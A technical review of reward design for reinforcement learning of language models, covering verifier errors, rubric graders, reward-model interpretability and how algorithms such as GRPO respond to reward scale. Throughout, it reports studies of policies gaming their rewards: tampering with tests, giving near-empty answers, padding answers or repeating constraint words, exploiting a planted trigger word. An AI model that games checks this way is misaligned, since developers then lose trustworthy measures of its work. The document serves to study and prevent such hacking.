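Half of the samples earn a reward of 1, so the group's mean reward is 0.5. GRPO makes both accepted answers more likely, including the hedge "1/2 or 2", and both rejected answers less likely, including "0.5".

Suppose training continues until the policy writes only accepted answers, in their original proportions. The reward rises from 50 to 100 per cent, but accuracy rises only from 62.5 to 75 per cent, because one answer in four is the hedge. Accuracy would end at 83 per cent if the rule made only the false acceptance, and at 100 per cent if it made only the false rejection, which would just teach the policy to write fractions.

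False rejections do more harm on hard questions. If a group of eight answers contains only one right answer, "0.5", and the rule rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that group. If the rule instead accepts only a hedged answer, that answer's reward is 0.875 above the mean and the right answer's is 0.125 below it.

A policy can sometimes work around a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that began answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected correct answers in English.

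### Rules and model-based verifiers in mathematics

The closest direct comparison is *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical training sets and had GPT-4o decide whether each matched the stored answer. Its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). They then tested three widely used rules on the answers written by a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

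About 99 per cent or more of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules also rejected some right answers. The simplest rule, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86 per cent of right answers on average. The two that can parse mathematical notation accepted 92 and 93 per cent. In a typical error, a rule rejected the policy's answer of "45°" because the stored answer was π/4. On science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the three rules accepted only 35 to 58 per cent of right answers. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

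A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. Huang and colleagues used one to check only the answers that the rule had rejected. With an untuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, the share of right answers that were accepted rose by about 3 percentage points. On three of the four sets, about 99 per cent of accepted answers were still right, but on the hardest set that share fell from 99 to 95 per cent.

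The team then used the verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for the first two training sets, and the score on a graduate-level science test for the third. "General-verifier" is a model that another team trained to check answers.

| Verifier | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct (science) |
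|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule and untuned model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule and the team's own fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding a second check by the untuned model or general-verifier raised the score by 2 to 4 points. The team reports no repeated runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the score rose on every set.

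Before training, the team's fine-tuned model had looked better than the untuned one, recognising 62 per cent of the right answers that the rule had rejected, compared with 49 per cent. To find out what went wrong, the team sampled answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o as an oracle, a stand-in for the truth. The training reward and the oracle's reward stayed close throughout with the rule alone and with the untuned model. With the fine-tuned model, they diverged after about 450 iterations. The training reward jumped, and the oracle's reward later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to give near-empty or meaningless answers that could pass. The mathematics scores in the table understate the damage, since they come from each run's best checkpoint and not its last.

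Some model-based verifiers are harder to exploit. xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's during training. Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on wrong answers designed to pass. xVerify accepted hardly any of them. The untuned model accepted one kind of near-empty answer 24 per cent of the time, although the policy never exploited this in training. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find the fault. If so, a verifier that small policies don't hack in a benchmark may still be hacked by larger ones.

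### Rules that accept wrong answers

Rules that match mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, which can pass a handful of tests. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, accept 15 per cent of base-model programs that a larger suite rejects, although inspection found only about half of these to be wrong. In logic puzzles that ask for a general rule behind some labelled examples, the verifier checked only the labels, and on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

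Mathematical verifiers can have faults too. One verifier in the synthesis accepted answers that were off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. The way a program extracts the final answer can also shift scores on a standard mathematics test by up to 10 points, which is enough to change a ranking.

Developers can look for such faults before training by fuzz-testing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers to arithmetic questions, tool-use requests and programming tasks, then checked each answer with two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. The buggy verifiers accepted 83, 87 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers respectively, and the strict ones accepted none.

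Those rates come from bugs that Ray planted, so they don't show how often working rules fail. Ray's results on repairs are more useful. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances in arithmetic from 83 to 23 per cent, and reading numbers more strictly removed the rest. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source library, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of the same type. A stricter alternative accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 right answers, but it failed to parse more of the inputs.

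Ray did not train a language model. A simple automatic search, using only the reward as feedback, found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 arithmetic trials. The search chose from a fixed pool of prepared answers, whereas a language model has to produce the exploit itself before training can reinforce it.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Some errors strike at random, whatever the answer looks like. Let ρ⁻ be the rate of false rejections and ρ⁺ the rate of false acceptances. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

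J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 14 per cent false rejections and 1 per cent false acceptances, J is 0.85, and training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without the reversals. This tolerance depends on the model. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed.

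Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are far more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, altered an arithmetic verifier so that it accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word. Final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent without the fault. The policy did not exploit a fault that took effect only half the time, because using the trigger gained it too little reward.

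Researchers disagree about which kind of random error does more damage. In code experiments with J at 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, against 20.8 with no errors. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of school mathematics problems in which false rejections did more damage. The damage probably depends on the task and on how often the policy is right to begin with, so neither result shows how the two errors compare in general.

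### Does training amplify accepted errors or inherit them?

In the "1/2" example, one in four accepted answers was wrong both before and after training, because training removed the rejected answers and kept the proportions among the rest. The formula behind DPO gives the same result for the best policy under a KL penalty, since two answers with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities. On this account, a policy's accepted errors come from the base model.

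*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on either the original MBPP tests or a much larger set, with five seeds each. The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but held-out accuracy was almost the same with both sets. Wrong programs passed the tests as often at the first step as later in training, and base models without GRPO training also produced the same wrong programs.

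Other work shows accepted errors multiplying. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, then

accuracy = p(1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 60 to 90 per cent while q rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The reward rises by half, but accuracy falls from 42 to 36 per cent.

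Whether q grows depends on how the policy's weights connect the different kinds of answer. Let G, H and N stand for right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and let s be the direction in which the weights must move to make each kind more likely. Then q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative. It reflects that the more accepted answers are wrong, the more each update reinforces these errors. The other term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that replace rejected answers with right ones also favour accepted errors over right answers, and negative if they help the policy avoid accepted errors. Growth in q can therefore lead to further growth, but it can also reverse.

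Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite a string of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were right. The team had made exploitation easy by first fine-tuning the model on a mixture that included wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

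They also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives right answers and accepted errors the same reward, so the record would be identical if the two were swapped. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 per cent of the final answers were right.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept the number of false acceptances constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

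Under GRPO, when the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points from the base model's level of about 13 per cent. When the reward accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share rose by 66 points. Because the problems share the network's weights, rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. In a parallel experiment where each problem had its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

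Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of false acceptances. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed scattered false acceptances. Accuracy was higher with the first repair than with the second, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one.

Li and colleagues' explanation predicts that errors will grow little on MBPP, because the faults in its tests differ from task to task. Khalifa and colleagues, whose experiments appear in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, studied an exploit that works on every task, in which the policy tampers with the tests. After fine-tuning on data in which 1.2 per cent of examples contained the exploit, two of six models began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Li and colleagues present their explanation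 only as a hypothesis, and in their experiments the learning rate could also determine whether errors grew or shrank. Nobody has yet measured how widely the errors that a reward accepts from a large language model are shared across prompts.

### Flawed verifiers measured against an exact answer

Most of these experiments judge the truth with another model or a larger test suite, which has errors of its own. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the truth exactly. The policy explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check which features matter in each case.

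The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with an exact verifier and with seven kinds of flawed verifier. The true reward started at 0.73. The table shows its final value for five of the flaws, with two values where the team ran two seeds.

| Flaw in the verifier | Final true reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84, 0.91 | Explanations improved |
| No penalty for naming irrelevant features | 0.67, 0.64 | Policy padded its explanations |
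| Checks only the decision | 0.71 | Almost nothing to learn from |
| Misreads 5 per cent of features | 0.82 | Explanations improved slightly less |
| Misreads 15 per cent of features | 0.68, 0.65 | Explanations got worse |
| Misreads 30 per cent of features | 0.64 | Explanations got worse |
| One access rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 | No clear harm |
| A language model reads the explanation | 0.87 | No clear harm |

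In one run without the penalty for irrelevant features, the flawed verifier gave an average reward of 0.94 on held-out cases, while the true reward was 0.67. The policy had learned to name nearly every feature. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every answer already had the right decision, so all rewards in a group were equal, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing.

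The team could largely predict these outcomes before training from the selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. This error was 0.21 without the penalty for irrelevant features and 0.50, no better than chance, when the verifier checked only the decision. A verifier that misjudged how good the explanations were but ranked them roughly correctly did little harm, because GRPO compares answers within a group. For the same selection error, overly generous verifiers did more damage than overly strict ones.

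The size of the loss did not replicate. Leaving out the penalty lowered true reward by about 0.22 in the original set-up, but by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs on a second implementation. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the numerical precision and the number of weights they trained, and none accounted for the difference. The direction was more reliable in that true reward fell in all ten runs, although only seven of the losses exceeded two standard errors.

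### Constraints met to the letter

A rule can work as written and still make a policy worse if it checks only part of what users want. For example, a program can easily check formatting constraints, such as whether an answer contains a given word three times or stays below 100 words, but not whether the answer helps the user.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a test of 58 such constraints that models had not seen in training. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a different set of constraints, which included those from IFEval, the older test of the same skill. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval 2.

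| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rule and learned reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

When trained with the rule-based reward alone, the policy met many more constraints, but its general quality fell by more than a third. One prompt was a question about the most profitable price for a pot of flowers, and the response had to include certain unrelated words. Instead of answering, the policy repeated those words over and over.

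To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. An answer that met a constraint gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the general quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The learned reward helped because it could partly assess whether an answer addressed the question, which the rule did not check.

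Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27 to 45 per cent, but a judge model's rating of how well the answers met the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by an average of 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraint before training. In the smallest model, answers shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, whereas learned reward models often lengthen them.

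Publicly released models show the pattern too. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with further training on verifiable rewards met more constraints and gave worse answers. That training included other tasks, so the constraints may not be the only cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.3 for its answer to a request with no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but scored 2.

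A stronger KL penalty protected quality mainly by preventing learning. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left the IFBench score less than one point above its starting value. Yoon and colleagues had more success with a bonus for answers that, given the request without the constraint, were about as probable under the starting model as that model's own answers. Averaged over the five set-ups, quality stayed at 4.6 and the IFBench score rose to 35 per cent, a little under half the gain from the rule alone. The bonus needed an upper limit because, without one, the smallest model wrote long, repetitive text and its quality fell to 1.9, below the 2.2 it reached with the rule alone.

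## Is a rule-based reward easier to understand than a learned one?

Spangher and colleagues included the ROUGE-and-length rule in their benchmark for "greater interpretability of reward". Interpretability could mean being able to read the formula, explain why an answer got its score, or predict how a policy will behave after training. A rule is clearly easier to read than a learned reward if it is published, but Spangher and colleagues did not publish theirs. A rule usually makes scores easier to explain too. It does not dependably make the trained policy's behavior easier to predict, because the result of training also depends on the policy and the answers it samples.

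### Taking a rule's score apart

An earlier example used an invented rule to score summaries of a student's post about a roommate who left owing rent. The rule was ROUGE-L with b = 1, minus 0.02 for every word beyond twelve. The reference summary was "My roommate left without paying rent. Should I sue him?" Here are two new summaries.

Summary C: "My roommate moved out owing three months' rent and ignores messages. Should I sue him?"

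Summary D: "My roommate paid his rent. Should I move out too?"

| | Summary C (true) | Summary D (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 15 | 10 |
| Words shared in order with the reference | 7 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 14/25 = 0.56 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Length penalty | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table fully explains both scores, and the formula gives the exact effect of any edit. For example, deleting "and ignores messages" from Summary C would raise its ROUGE-L to 14/22, or 0.64, and remove the penalty. But neither ROUGE-L nor the penalty depends on whether a summary is true, so an accurate summary and a false one can earn the same total.

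Researchers can also use the formula to predict, roughly, that training will discourage details missing from the references. It is harder to predict what the policy will write instead, because the policy isn't given the reference. It can only learn wording that tends to match many references, and which wording it learns depends on the data and on what it already tends to write. The verifiers in the previous section were readable programs too, yet their errors multiplied in some experiments and not in others. Arunkumar and colleagues used selection error as a predictor. Researchers can measure this error without reading a verifier's code, and they could also measure it for a learned reward wherever they know the truth.

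### Editing answers to test a reward model

A learned reward model outputs a single score with no terms to inspect, but researchers can alter one feature of an answer and see how the score changes. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be more accurate. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only one attribute.

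The rewriter also makes other changes, such as correcting typos, so the team had it rewrite the answer a second time to restore the attribute, and compared the two rewrites. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel. A review full of typos that began with "It" scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and the second with "It" again, and both scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowered the score by two points. The method relies on the rewriter's side effects being similar in both directions and simply adding to the score.

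For several leading reward models, simply comparing averages gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same procedure to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in answers. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers and compared the majority's choice with those of four open reward models and three commercial language models. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. For the reward models, the rate was above 50 per cent on jargon and vagueness but about 15 per cent on lists, which people also liked. On average, the features correlated at +0.36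 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

The models preferred the wordier answer only 60.1 per cent of the time, which fits Reber and colleagues' finding that length has a modest effect. But even a slight preference may be enough to produce the much longer answers that Singhal and colleagues observed after PPO. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects a policy trained with that model.

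A bias can also be hard to remove after it is found. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, and their disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

### Named attributes and internal features

Another approach is to build a reward model whose score comes in parts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained ArmoRM to predict ratings for 19 named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

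R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity))

Here rᵢ is the score for attribute i, and the weights gᵢ(x) are never negative and sum to 1. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the team chose each λᵢ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model the team built it from, so splitting the score did not reduce accuracy. But neural networks still produce every attribute score and weight, so a reader can learn that an answer scored well for helpfulness but not why. The correction for verbosity may also fail once training produces answers unlike those in the reference dataset.

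*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) splits the score more finely. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The researchers attached a sparse autoencoder halfway through the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and made the reward a weighted sum of the active features, at most 192 out of 65,536. When they increased the weight of a safety feature, safe answers to risky prompts scored higher and other scores hardly changed. Their model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

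The labels on the features are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote each label after reading texts that activated the feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature as being about communication, privacy and ethics, but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line inviting further questions. A policy might raise its reward by adding that line, and readers of the label would not expect this. In *SparseRM* (2025), a similar reward model, four of the ten most prominent features for questions about truthfulness concerned whether a statement was correct, while others concerned joking or summing up.

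Even an exact breakdown of a reward model's score can mislead about which components cause it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, divided the scores of two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork, among 64 internal components, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in score. On one pair, a component in Skywork's last layer contributed most to the score, but swapping one in the first layer changed the score most. Across components, the correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages are imprecise because they come from only three pairs per model, but they don't support treating a large contribution as a cause. Nadaf also proposes, but has not yet run, an experiment to test whether such tools can predict, before training, which quality a policy will sacrifice.

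### Written criteria applied by a model

Some rewards combine written rules with a language model that applies them. People can read the criteria and the arithmetic, but they cannot see how the model judges each criterion.

OpenAI used this approach to teach models when and how to refuse unsafe requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental". A grader, itself a language model, reads an answer and says whether each statement is true. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φᵢ, and the total reward is

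R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where r is an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Suppose that an apology has a weight of 1 and judgemental language a weight of −2. A refusal with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 would then gain 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. In practice, a program fits the weights in a few minutes on a laptop so that the total reward ranks sample answers as the written policy requires.

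Using the probability of "yes" gives a finer scale than asking for a score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, when asked for a number between 0 and 1, mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper also reports that a choice between "yes" and "no" is unreliable when the rule is irrelevant to the prompt, for example when a rule about animal protection is applied to a question about cybercrime.

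The same written rules can produce very different rewards, depending on the grader. In Mu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the individual statements ranged from 44 per cent with the smallest grader to 94 per cent with the largest. Using the largest, they compared three policies in a human evaluation:

| Training reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
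| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the other two columns. The written rules beat the human safety data on F1 because the policy trained with the rules refused far fewer safe requests, although the human data led to the safest answers. The rules' lead over the helpfulness-only reward is little more than one standard error.

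The team noticed a fault in an earlier reward model, trained on the human safety data, only after PPO had finished. The policy refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data had too few comparisons in which labelers preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The team then found that the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. They could have checked those scores before PPO without understanding any of the model's weights.

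Checklists extend written criteria to ordinary requests. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each prompt and weighted each question by importance. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. If a program could check a question exactly, the team included its result in the average. They then used the weighted total to choose the preferred answer in each pair for DPO.

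| Source of preferences | IFEval, average | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

InFoBench, like IFEval, tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. On AlpacaEval, Skywork beat the checklist by a large margin, so the paper's title claims too much. The judge used with the checklist was also much larger than either reward model. But the same judge did worse without a checklist, which suggests that the written questions helped. In early runs, policies still sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the team added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

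Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in more detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The reward was the total weight of the criteria that a grader marked as met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Three stronger models checked the grader's verdicts.

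With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The reward records a verdict on every criterion, so the team could classify all 53,447 wrong credits, which a single score would not have allowed. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The mix of errors was similar for both graders and hardly changed during training, so a developer could have learned the likely kinds of error from a sample of early answers, but not how common they would become.

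A more accurate grader did not fix the rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a grader using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims. Reading the rubric would have helped predict this, since anyone who added up the weights could see that extra claims raised the score.

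Reading a rubric does not reveal the grader's biases. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), more explicit scoring guidelines brought a grader closer to human annotators. But in real training, several biases can act at once and be hard to tell apart. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted known biases in a grader to study how policies exploit them.

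### "Constitutional AI" and the ROUGE rule

Spangher and colleagues misleadingly describe their rule as a "constitutional AI" style reward model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write general principles and a language model applies them to produce training data, including comparisons between answers. A reward model then learns from those comparisons. Mu and colleagues quote "choose the response that is less harmful" as a typical principle and object that it leaves the definition of harmful to the model. Their method uses narrower statements and puts the grader's outputs directly into the reward.

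The ROUGE rule scores word overlap with a reference text, whereas constitutional AI needs no reference text and uses a model to interpret principles. A model told to prefer the more faithful summary could rank Summary C above Summary D, but the ROUGE rule must score them equally. The model could also choose wrongly, and reading the principle would not explain why. Results from Spangher and colleagues' rule-trained policies are therefore evidence about word overlap as a reward, but they do not show how the same algorithms would perform with constitutional AI.

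## Why would a different reward favour a different algorithm?

Some algorithms use the reward only to rank answers, while others also use the gaps between their scores. Algorithms also differ in how far they move the policy from the SFT model. Changing the reward can therefore help one algorithm and hurt another, even when both start from the same model and train on the same prompts.

### Order, gaps and size

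Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, and a learned reward model scores them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. On a second prompt, a verifier accepts one of the four answers, and on a third it accepts all four. The table shows each answer's advantage, which is its weight in the update. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Rewards | REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | GRPO |
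|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under REINFORCE, the single right answer has 50 times the advantage of the answer that scored 0.93. Under GRPO, the ratio is only 1.3, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Replacing the verifier with this reward model would therefore shrink REINFORCE's updates far more than GRPO's.

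Best-of-N cloning imitates the highest-scoring answer regardless of by how much it outscored the others. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-N gives the same results after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) shows the same for a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N. The same is true of online DPO, because its loss uses only which of two answers scored higher.

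GRPO is sensitive to more kinds of change in the reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that a standardised advantage stays the same when a constant is added to the reward or the reward is multiplied by a positive number. Other transformations do change the advantage. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but the advantages become −1.00, −0.71, 0.14 and 1.57. Right-or-wrong rewards have only two values, so any increasing transformation of them is equivalent to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how GRPO cancels a rescaling of such rewards but not a transformation of continuous ones.

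REINFORCE without a baseline would weight the first four answers by 0.90 to 0.93, so it would push all of them up by nearly the same amount. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the expected update. The constant does make single updates noisier, because they then depend mostly on which answers the policy happens to sample.

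The scale of the reward also affects how strongly the KL penalty restrains some algorithms. For REINFORCE and PPO, doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL weight, β. Standard GRPO standardises the reward but not the KL penalty, so doubling the reward changes nothing. Suppose ROUGE scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and reward-model scores have a standard deviation of 1. A β of 0.05 with ROUGE then restrains REINFORCE as much as a β of 0.5 with the reward model. Spangher and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.3, so in this example their weakest penalty with ROUGE would restrain REINFORCE more than their strongest with the reward model. However, some of their best values of β were higher with ROUGE and others were higher with the reward model, so scale cannot be the whole explanation.

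Without a KL penalty, the overall scale of the reward matters less. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to have almost no effect on their PPO runs, because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradients. But Adam does not correct for scores being more widely spaced on one prompt than on another.

The gaps between reward scores would matter even to an algorithm that found the best policy for the penalised objective. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers, one that people would prefer to a reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another that they would prefer 99.9 per cent of the time. With β at 1 and a raw Bradley–Terry reward, optimisation multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. The paper's transformation, which flattens high scores, reduces that factor to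 1.01. This transformation would change what PPO learns but leave best-of-N and online DPO unchanged. *InfAlign* (2024) finds that the best transformation depends on the starting policy, the reward model and how developers will sample answers from the finished model.

### Small gaps and ties

GRPO's division enlarges small gaps between rewards, including gaps that don't reflect quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward as true quality plus noise and argues that, when answers are about equally good, the division mainly amplifies the noise. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward, removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. Removing it made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

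Rewards with several parts can cause a worse problem. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, and one also loses 0.02 for being a word too long. GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58, the same values it would give if the penalty were 2 points. REINFORCE with a baseline would give −0.015 and 0.005. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents trained with a small extra reward for predictions. Training collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range, because GRPO cancelled the weight whenever all attempts at a task failed.

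*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows a similar risk for fractional rewards, such as the share of 40 people who named an item that the policy recommends. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify one person's vote up to 40-fold. One run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, but the same reward worked in another set-up that also controlled length.

*MO-GRPO* shows that changing the weight of one part of the reward can also reverse the order of two answers. Summaries C and D of the roommate post tied at 0.50 under ROUGE-L minus 0.02 for each word beyond twelve. If the penalty were 0.01 per word, C would score 0.53, and if it were 0.04, C would score 0.44, while D would stay at 0.50. Such a reversal affects every algorithm that uses the reward, including those that use only the order of the answers.

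Ties are common with verifiers. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

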